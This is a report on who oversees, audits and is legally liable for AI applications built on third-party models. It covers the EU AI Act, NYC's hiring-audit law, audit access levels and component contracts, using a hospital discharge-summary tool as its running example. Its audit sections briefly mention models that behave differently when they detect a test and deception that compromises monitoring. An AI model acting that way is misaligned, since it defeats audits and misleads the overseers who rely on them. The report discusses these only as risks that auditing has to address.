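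The team then sent the same requests to the underlying models. GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPT in 93% of 688 cases. It also failed in 348 (91%) of the 382 cases where the custom GPT had failed. Most of the behaviour therefore came from the model, and OpenAI could change it for every custom GPT at once. The romantic cases are less clear, because OpenAI's rule forbids custom GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship. A general chatbot that goes along with one romantic request may not break that rule.

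GPT-4o also judged replies from products built on OpenAI's own models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. It agreed with a human on 39 of 40 replies, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 13%. The researchers left out requests disguised as stories or role-play because human annotators could barely agree on whether the replies broke the rules. A store would have the same difficulty enforcing a vague rule, even if it could test many products.

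Automated testing of all 782 custom GPTs cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents each. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25 per GPT, or nearly $1,000 for the whole set. A store could run the automated tests on the same set every week for about $520 a year, and repeat them whenever it changed a model. The store could also read each GPT's instructions, which the researchers could not see.

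Even when violations are easy to find, a store may not act on them. When the researchers reported their results, OpenAI asked them to submit a public form for each custom GPT, which was impractical for hundreds. Two weeks later, seven of the reported products were no longer in the store. A store can also set a rule without properly checking that products follow it. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that OpenAI required outside services to link to a privacy policy but did not review what the link led to. Of 109 such services, 92 had a working link to a policy, and one custom GPT used a placeholder address.

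OpenAI has since opened a directory for apps from outside companies. Developers submit each app for review with testing guidelines and technical details, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reports that the directory had more than 300 apps by March 2026. Testing 300 apps the way the researchers did would cost about $4, at 1.3 cents each. But those tests examined only what a chatbot wrote, and an app that books a trip or changes an account also needs tests of what it does.

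A company that supplies hospital record systems could use the same approach for the tools it hosts. After each model update, it could run a shared set of fictional patients through every summarisation tool and check the summaries for missing medicines. The company could then find a problem with long records before each hospital had to find it separately. The shared test would not show that the retrieval software skips the type of note where one hospital keeps its medication plans, unless that hospital contributed a test record with a plan in such a note.

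## Who is legally responsible for oversight along the supply chain?

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of them compulsory and divides the work between the model provider, the developer and the deployer. The model provider's duties already apply, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, and lawmakers passed it partly because the technical standards and national supervisors that the Act depends on were not ready.

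### Is the discharge tool high-risk?

The Act's main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its purpose, such as deciding which emergency patients need care first. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law regulates and that an outside body must assess.

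A tool that only summarizes notes may meet neither test. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that software giving clinical guidance for individual patients is likely to count as a medical device. EU law requires an outside assessment of all medical devices except some in the lowest-risk class. So if the discharge tool also recommended follow-up treatment, it would probably be high-risk.

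Leaving out the blood thinner would be equally dangerous in both versions, but the classification depends heavily on the purpose the developer states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and less on what could go wrong. The rule on safety components is an exception. In the Commission's example, software meant to make a gas appliance more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. But this rule applies only to parts of regulated products, so it would not cover a summarising tool inside an ordinary record system.

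A hospital also can't avoid the high-risk classification of an Annex III system by having a clinician review its output. Under the draft guidelines, human oversight is a duty that follows from that classification. If one module of a larger system serves a listed purpose, the whole system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how national authorities are likely to apply the Act.

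Suppose, then, that the records company's tool recommends follow-up treatment and is a high-risk medical device. The main duties would be these:

| Who | Duty | Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and inform developers | Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Model provider and developer | Agree in writing on information and technical access | Article 25 | 2 August 2028 |
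| Developer | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital | Assign competent overseers, monitor the tool and report incidents | Article 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Developer | Monitor the tool after sale | Article 72 | 2 August 2028, in practice |

A tool already on the EU market before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. This could tempt developers to release products early and then avoid improving them. However, a developer has to replace the model when its provider retires it, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption will not last long. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

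### What the model provider must tell the developer

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a model provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first covers how the provider trained and tested the model, with the results, and goes to the authorities on request. The second goes to developers and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

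Annex XII sets the minimum contents of the developers' version. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, size, licence, and maximum input length, as well as information about its training data. The list omits test results, known failures, and advance notice of updates. A provider could therefore tell the records company how long a patient record can be without saying how often the model drops an instruction from a record of that length. The general duty to explain limitations arguably covers this, but the provider initially decides how much detail to give and may protect its trade secrets.

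Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Cooley, 2026).

The Omnibus strengthened the developer's position. Under Article 25, the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply with the Act. The amended text names suppliers of AI models, including open-source general-purpose models, and authorities can fine companies that break the rule. The records company could use this agreement to ask for test results on long records, notice before model updates, and access to the old version for comparison. A small developer may still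 struggle to get good terms from a large provider, although the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

### Who counts as the provider of the finished tool

In EU law, the provider of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The records company is the provider of the discharge tool. A hospital in the EU that built its own tool would be both provider and deployer.

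A hospital that buys a tool can also become its legal provider in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract may divide the work differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. An emergency department might do this by using a general chatbot to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

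The original provider then no longer has a provider's duties for that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid this duty with a line in its terms, and the emergency department would then take on a provider's duties without a right to that help. This gives hospitals a strong reason to control unofficial uses of AI.

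Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a substantial modification. Such a modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. The same definition determines when the records company needs a new assessment of its own tool. The company could describe in the first assessment how it will test and introduce new model versions, so that routine updates do not each require a new assessment. New versions appear so often that the number of reassessments will depend largely on how broad a plan the assessors accept.

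### When fine-tuning makes a developer a model provider

A developer that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of a new model, with the duties in Article 53. Under the Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Developers often do not know how much computing power the original training used, and Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for such cases.

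Hardly any developer of a hospital tool would come close to the threshold. If the records company fine-tuned a model on 20,000 past admissions, each with 21,000 tokens of notes and summary, it would use 420 million tokens. The computing power needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion, or 12,000 times what the company used. Even above the threshold, the company would have to document only its modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

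The threshold spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they did not train. But computing power is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, since even brief fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards. A company that weakened a customer-service chatbot's safeguards in this way would probably have neither a model provider's duties nor those for a high-risk system. The discharge tool's developer would at least have to show that its finished product meets the high-risk requirements.

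### The duty of human oversight

The Act divides human oversight between the company that designs the system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
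- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For the discharge tool, the records company could tell doctors which types of note the software skips, show every medication change beside the draft, and make the draft easy to discard. The developer can build such measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. A developer could therefore rely heavily on an instruction that doctors must check every draft.

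Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the Omnibus relaxed a separate duty on general AI training for staff, but not this oversight duty. The hospital must also make sure the input data are relevant and representative, to the extent it controls them. Its doctors write the notes, but the records company's software selects which ones reach the model, so the hospital has only partial control over the input.

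Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time for each review. The words "effectively" and "support" could be read to require both, but courts and regulators will have to decide. Since even confident reviewers miss errors, a hospital that merely names a trained doctor may satisfy the wording without protecting patients much.

### Monitoring after sale

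Under Article 72, the developer must collect and review experience from the tool's use so that it can correct problems quickly. Its plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

A developer that cannot read the drafts, like the one at Groningen, depends on hospitals for evidence. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the hospital to monitor the tool and pass on relevant information. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use puts patients at risk, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend the tool.

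Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. If the patient has a stroke because the summary left out his blood thinner, the hospital must report it immediately, first to the developer and then to the authority. But it can do so only if somebody connects the stroke with a summary from weeks earlier. The hospital must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and at least six months. Six months might be too short if the harm appears late or investigators need to compare several versions of the tool.

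### Which authority supervises the tool

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor under the Act for most applications developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. The same applies to AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines, and it receives reports of serious incidents.

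Medical devices and other regulated products are exceptions, as are certain uses in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts. If OpenAI sold a discharge tool that counted as a medical device, a national authority would supervise it.

When different companies make the model and the application, supervision is divided. The AI Office supervises the model provider, and a national authority supervises the records company and the hospital. If a model update made discharge summaries worse, the national authority would see the harm but might lack the technical details. It can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, which helps once somebody suspects the model is the cause.

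### Who should carry the duties?

The four common answers assign responsibility to whoever controls the cause of the harm, whoever could foresee the harm, whoever benefits from the product, or whoever is best able to prevent or pay for the harm. The table applies these answers to two faults, either of which could remove the blood thinner from the summary.

| Principle | Retrieval software skips a type of note | Model drops instructions from long records |
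|---|---|---|
| Control | Records company | Model provider, though the records company could shorten the input or change models |
| Foreseeability | Records company, and a hospital that knows where its doctors write their plans | Model provider for the general weakness, records company for its effect on patients |
| Benefit | All three organisations | All three organisations |
| Capability | Records company for prevention, the largest company for payment | Usually the model provider |

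The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a model bill for US states that the companies behind the most advanced models have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. It says these companies are therefore best placed to prevent harm, yet use contracts to pass liability to their business customers. A second model bill from the institute would make the companies strictly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness, and would void contracts that force others to cover the companies' losses.

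This argument is convincing when the fault is in the model. The records company cannot retrain GPT-4o, and a contract that makes it pay for the model's faults gives the model provider less reason to repair them. But the model provider cannot see which notes the retrieval software skips, and may not know that a hospital is using the model. Making the provider pay for harm caused by skipped notes would do little to prevent more of it. The provider might respond by banning medical uses or raising prices, while the records company would have less reason to be careful.

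Control over a particular fault is the best basis for deciding who must prevent it. Benefit does not identify any one party here, and assigning responsibility by capability would often put the burden on the richest company regardless of what went wrong. Assigning it by control works only if information also moves along the chain, which is why the written agreement in Article 25 is important.

Control is a less practical basis for deciding who pays compensation, because patients can't find out which component failed. It would be fairer to let them claim from one company and leave the companies to divide the cost. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which is separate from the AI Act, takes roughly this approach. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the maker of the finished product or of a defective component. Member states have until 9 December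 2026 to put it into national law.

### The United States

Some US laws regulate a single use of AI, whichever model is involved. New York City's audit law for hiring tools is one example, and California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is another. Under AB 3030, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their care must include a notice that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a person. It can omit the notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.

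The California law would cover take-home instructions for the patient, but not a summary for another doctor. It is much easier to follow than the AI Act because it gives one organisation one clear duty. But it places no duty on the records company or the model provider, and it waives the notice for messages that have been reviewed. Since physicians can miss errors in drafted messages, some patients could receive a wrong message without the notice.

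Several federal proposals would instead place duties on the companies that train models, which US bills usually call developers. None had become law as of early December 2026.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would make these companies liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).
- **The FRONTIER Act** is a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Transformer reports that a later version sets no binding federal safety standards.
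- **The Great American AI Act**, a discussion draft from June 2026, also concentrates on the most advanced models. Its requirements would not apply to most companies that merely use AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).
- **The Trump America AI Act**, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, explains.
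- **The RISE Act**, a 2025 bill, would partly protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

The SAFE AI Act and the RISE Act would move liability in opposite directions. Under the SAFE AI Act, the model provider would have a financial reason to prevent behaviour nobody asked for, such as an agent sending a patient's records to the wrong pharmacy. It is less clear whether leaving one line out of a summary would count as an "action". The RISE Act would give developers and hospitals more information about the model but leave them with more of the risk. This makes sense for them only if the disclosures cover the weaknesses that matter in their product, and a provider unfamiliar with the product may not know which weaknesses those are.

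## Who audits applications, with what access, and do the audits work?

A law can require an audit without giving the auditor enough access to do it well. The hospital, the records company and the model provider each hold part of the evidence about the discharge tool, and an auditor hired by one of them usually cannot examine what the others hold. New York City has required independent audits of some hiring tools since 2023, which makes its law the best available test of whether mandatory application audits work.

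### What an auditor can see

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by the investigator's level of access, regardless of employer. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the prompts, logs and retrieval data around the model, but not the model itself. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data. *Access Denied* (2025) describes a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documents such as internal evaluations. The table applies these terms to the discharge tool.

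| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could learn about the missing blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer's descriptions and published results | Whether the developer claims that the tool reports medication changes |
| Black-box | Test records go in, drafts come out | How often drafts omit a change that is in the record |
| Grey-box | System prompt, retrieval settings, logs | Whether the software skipped the note or the model ignored it |
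| White-box | The model's weights and training data | Possibly why the model ignores such instructions |
| Outside-the-box | Internal tests, complaints, records of decisions | Whether the company knew about the fault and what it did |

Terms for levels of access are not standard. *Access Denied* uses "grey-box access" to mean seeing some of the model's inner workings, which the records company could not offer. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors saw instead of relying on a label.

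### Opening the product but not the model

The records company can show an auditor every part of the discharge tool except the model that generates the text. Suppose the logs show that the note about the blood thinner reached the model and the draft still left it out. The auditor can rerun the request, shorten the record or try another model. Unless the provider agrees to help, she cannot study how it trained the model or find out whether the provider already knew about the weakness.

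A hospital that commissions its own audit can give the auditor even less access, because the hospital itself may not be allowed to see the system prompt. But it has the full patient records, which an auditor needs in order to recognise an omission. The most informative audit would use both the hospital's patient records and the logs held by the records company, so both organisations would have to agree to it.

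Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, and according to *Null Compliance* (2024), typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. This is more convincing when the audit finds no faults, because the model may still have weaknesses that the auditor's tests did not trigger. But if an auditor shows that an application's drafts omit medicines, that finding is valid whether or not anyone has audited the model.

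### Are queries enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors with access to the model's weights can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently than by guessing, study how the model arrives at an output, and fine-tune it to reveal abilities that its safety training hides. With internal documents, they can also check how the company developed the model and direct their tests at its likely weaknesses.

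*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, work regardless of its internals, and are easy to repeat. They also carry less risk than handing over the model. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than query access.

It also describes query results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong. The auditor may have queried a version or settings that customers don't use, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

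An auditor of the discharge tool should be able to find most everyday faults, and trace them to a component, by querying the tool and reading its logs. Few hospitals would learn much from the model's weights. White-box access matters more when an auditor has to rule out rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, which a few hundred ordinary patient records are unlikely to trigger.

Access could also depend on what the auditor finds. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that once risks are well understood and audits are standardised, auditors could receive some information only in cases of suspicion. A contract for the discharge tool could first give the auditor test records and logs, then require the records company to seek the model provider's help if an omission remains unexplained. However, *Access Denied* attributes many disputes over audit methods to low access, because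 a company can reply that outsiders tested the wrong thing and the outsiders cannot prove otherwise.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The level indicates how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The cost figures are the team's own rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | Can detect | Can miss |
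|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews, over months | About $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results | Faults in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
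| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring, over years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 the team thought that only the lowest level could be achieved immediately. It recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

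The proposal leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, but it could still help them. A records company could rely on one shared audit instead of assessing the model itself. It could also cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care, and its insurer would know more about the risks it was covering. These benefits are only predicted, and they depend on what the auditors test. In one of the team's sample conclusions, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A hospital would learn nothing from that about how the system handles long patient records. False medical information falls within the proposed scope, so developers could ask auditors to include a test for omissions.

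Audits are also slow compared with model releases. An AAL-2 audit takes months, while OpenAI has recently released a new Sol model about every six weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically if these change materially. A lapse would be a useful warning to developers, but there is no agreement on how large a change should cause one.

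The costs would also favour large suppliers. If an audit of the discharge tool cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, a records company with 500 hospital customers would pay $600 to $1,200 per hospital, while a start-up with five would pay $60,000 to $120,000. An audit of one narrow tool ought to be cheaper, but the start-up would still pay far more per hospital.

### What a certificate attests

Some audit guidelines distinguish between the companies in the supply chain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the same list of controls but different instructions in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and its companion guidelines for *Application Providers (AP)* and *AI Customers (AIC)*.

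| Organisation under audit | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Whether outside audits covered the training environment and data pipelines, and whether documents describe what changed since the last version |
| Application provider | Whether existing security reports covered AI risks, whether outside specialists attacked the product, and whether logs record the version in use |
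| Customer | Whether it audits its own use of AI, what its contracts require of suppliers, and how it responds when a supplier changes the model |

All three organisations should have an independent assessment at least once a year and another after any significant change. Under the guidelines, auditors should also confirm that customers do not rely solely on their suppliers' audits. This is good advice for a hospital, because its supplier's audit will not show whether doctors check the drafts.

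Most of the steps on auditing and application security involve checking whether a policy, test or log exists and whether somebody reviews it. They don't set a minimum accuracy for the product. An auditor could therefore confirm that the records company tests every release and tracks every fault without judging whether the remaining rate of omissions is acceptable.

Certificates for management systems have the same limit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard, including their competence and impartiality. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certification body found the management system adequate within a stated scope, so a certified organisation's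 application can still produce an incomplete discharge summary. Certification under an older standard, ISO/IEC 27001, concerns information security and may not cover AI risks at all.

A hospital should therefore read the scope before it relies on a certificate. It needs to know whether the audit covered the discharge tool, which version the auditors examined, and whether they compared any drafts with patients' notes.

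### New York City's test of compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

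The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 would warrant investigation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women are interviewed at a ninth of the rate of men.

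Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for these documents from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives a similar total of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

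These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden the report deep in its website. It might also have had an audit done and kept the results private.

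The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If all of them did, 5% complied with the duty to publish. If one in ten did, 46% complied, and if only the 18 that published did, 100% complied. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem, in which an observer can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

The published results are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

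In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

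The department relied mainly on complaints, but these were unlikely to reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

The department disputed that non-compliance was widespread. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, so nobody knows how many were real. Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for ten months by November 2026, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

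The lack of a published audit would be easier to interpret if every employer above a certain size filed a short public declaration that it uses a covered tool, with a link to the audit, or that it does not. Some declarations could still be false, but inspectors would have specific statements to check and could sample both kinds at random. A similar register for hospitals could list each clinical AI tool, its supplier and its latest audit.

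### Who pays, and who is independent

Under New York's law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the auditor will presumably want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a fixed fee doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor may expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings.

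They recommend safeguards from other industries. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, avoid depending heavily on one client, and keep consulting separate from auditing. People who move between an auditor and a company it audits should wait before working on that company's audits. The two highest assurance levels need stronger protections for auditors' funding and access. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

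The money for an audit could come from an insurer, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or the product's business customers. Insurers have reason to want accurate results because they pay for some of the harm. Hospitals that use the same discharge tool, for example, could share the cost of one audit and choose the auditor together. They would want to know about omissions, although each might hope that the others would pay. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such arrangements work and did not recommend a particular one.

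*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) and Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* both point out that outside auditors can still lose access because of their independence. A legal right of access would help because the auditor would no longer need the company's goodwill. Without one, a hospital buying a tool can at least require in the contract that an auditor of its choice be given access.

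Auditors also need to be checked. New York's department had the published reports but missed most of the problems that the comptroller's staff found. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies.

### Do audits reduce harm?

Good evidence shows that outside testers find faults and that companies repair some of them. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems that developers addressed before releasing the models. Participants in Singapore's Assurance Pilot and its successor reported similar benefits for applications. These cases do not show how many faults remain or how much harm the repairs prevented.

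Evidence that compulsory audits change what companies do is much weaker. New York's law produced some public reports and a market for auditors. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The law requires auditors to measure one narrow kind of bias, so Bogen considers the audits useful for comparing tools but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of governance and risk assessment to the law's calculations. These checks make the audit more thorough and might make it more effective, but they do not show that candidates fare better.

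The claim that certified applications harm fewer people is weaker still. Better-run companies are more likely to seek certificates, so a lower rate of harm from certified applications would not prove that certification helped. A fairer test would be to audit hospitals' discharge tools in random order and compare signed summaries from hospitals that had already had an audit with those from hospitals still waiting. If audits cut the rate of serious omissions from 4% to 2%, reviewers would need about 1,100 summaries from each group to detect the difference, and more if summaries from the same hospital tended to share faults. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 2,200 summaries would take clinicians roughly 730 hours.

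## Should oversight be built from separate, replaceable parts?

An audit of the discharge tool can go out of date whenever its model, retrieval software or filter changes. If auditors could check each component separately and keep the results, they would have to repeat only part of the work after a change, and companies that use the same component could share the results of its audit. How well this works depends on how far the tool's safety follows from the safety of its components.

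### Modular and extensible oversight

Oversight is modular if people can check, reuse and replace its parts separately, and extensible if they can add new risks, tests or uses without rebuilding the rest. A scheme can be modular without being extensible, or extensible without being modular.

Suppose a hospital tests the finished tool on a set of 300 fictional patients. If staff start to worry about children's doses, they can add some children to the set without changing anything else, so the scheme is extensible. It isn't modular, though, because every result depends on the whole tool. When the supplier replaces the filter, the hospital has to run the whole set again.

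Suppose the records company tests the retrieval software, the model and the filter separately, and can repeat or replace any one test without changing the others. This scheme is modular, but all three tests check how the tool handles medication changes. If a hospital also wants to know whether the tool recommends different follow-up for men and women, the company has to write new tests for the components and work out again how the results combine.

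*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source testing tool that programmers can extend with plug-ins. A new measure or set of test cases added this way appears in the tool's menus and results pages without further changes. The team checked the tool's 18 measures against standard software libraries, so these should calculate correctly. But a new measure can calculate correctly without detecting anything that matters to patients, and somebody still has to choose its pass mark.

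### Contracts between components

Engineers who build systems from separate parts often write a contract for each part, which states a guarantee about the part and the assumptions under which that guarantee holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that another service supplies a valid refund limit, and guarantees that the agent stays within it. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can refund too much without breaking its contract.

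What one part guarantees has to satisfy what the next part assumes. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe contracts for a self-steering ferry that they helped assess at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. One component guarantees predictions of where obstacles will be. The planning component assumes it receives these predictions and guarantees a safe next position, and a third component moves the ferry there. The organisation that runs the ferry also has a contract, in which it guarantees that it will enter a valid route and a safe minimum distance.

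The table shows what contracts for the discharge tool could look like, with invented failure rates.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Broken in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Clinicians write medication plans in one of six listed types of note | The request contains every medication plan and is no longer than 20,000 tokens | 1% of requests |
| Model, with its system prompt | The request contains every medication plan and is no longer than 20,000 tokens | The draft states every planned change and invents none | 0.5% |
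| Filter | The draft is a discharge summary in English | The doctor receives the draft unaltered | 0.2% |

If all the assumptions hold, the doctor can receive a draft that is missing a planned change only when at least one component breaks its guarantee. So at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.2% = 1.7% of drafts fail, or 340 a year in a hospital with 20,000 annual discharges. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents such as care robots. It states the rule in terms of success rates, which for this example gives at least 0.99 + 0.995 + 0.998 − 2 = 0.983.

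This works even if the components do not fail independently. When two of them fail on the same request, the sum of their failure rates counts that request twice, so the true rate is lower than the sum. If each component fails exactly as often as its limit allows, the total is between 1% (maximum overlap) and 1.7% (no overlap), and independent failures would give 1.69%. Overlapping failures lower the total here, although they are dangerous when one check is supposed to catch what another misses.

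Each failure rate needs its own tests. To support each of the three limits with 95% confidence, the company needs 299 tests without a failure for the retrieval software, 598 for the model and 1,497 for the filter. Even then, it can be only 85% confident that all three limits hold at once. Testing the whole tool would support the 1.7% figure directly, with 95% confidence, after 175 tests without a failure.

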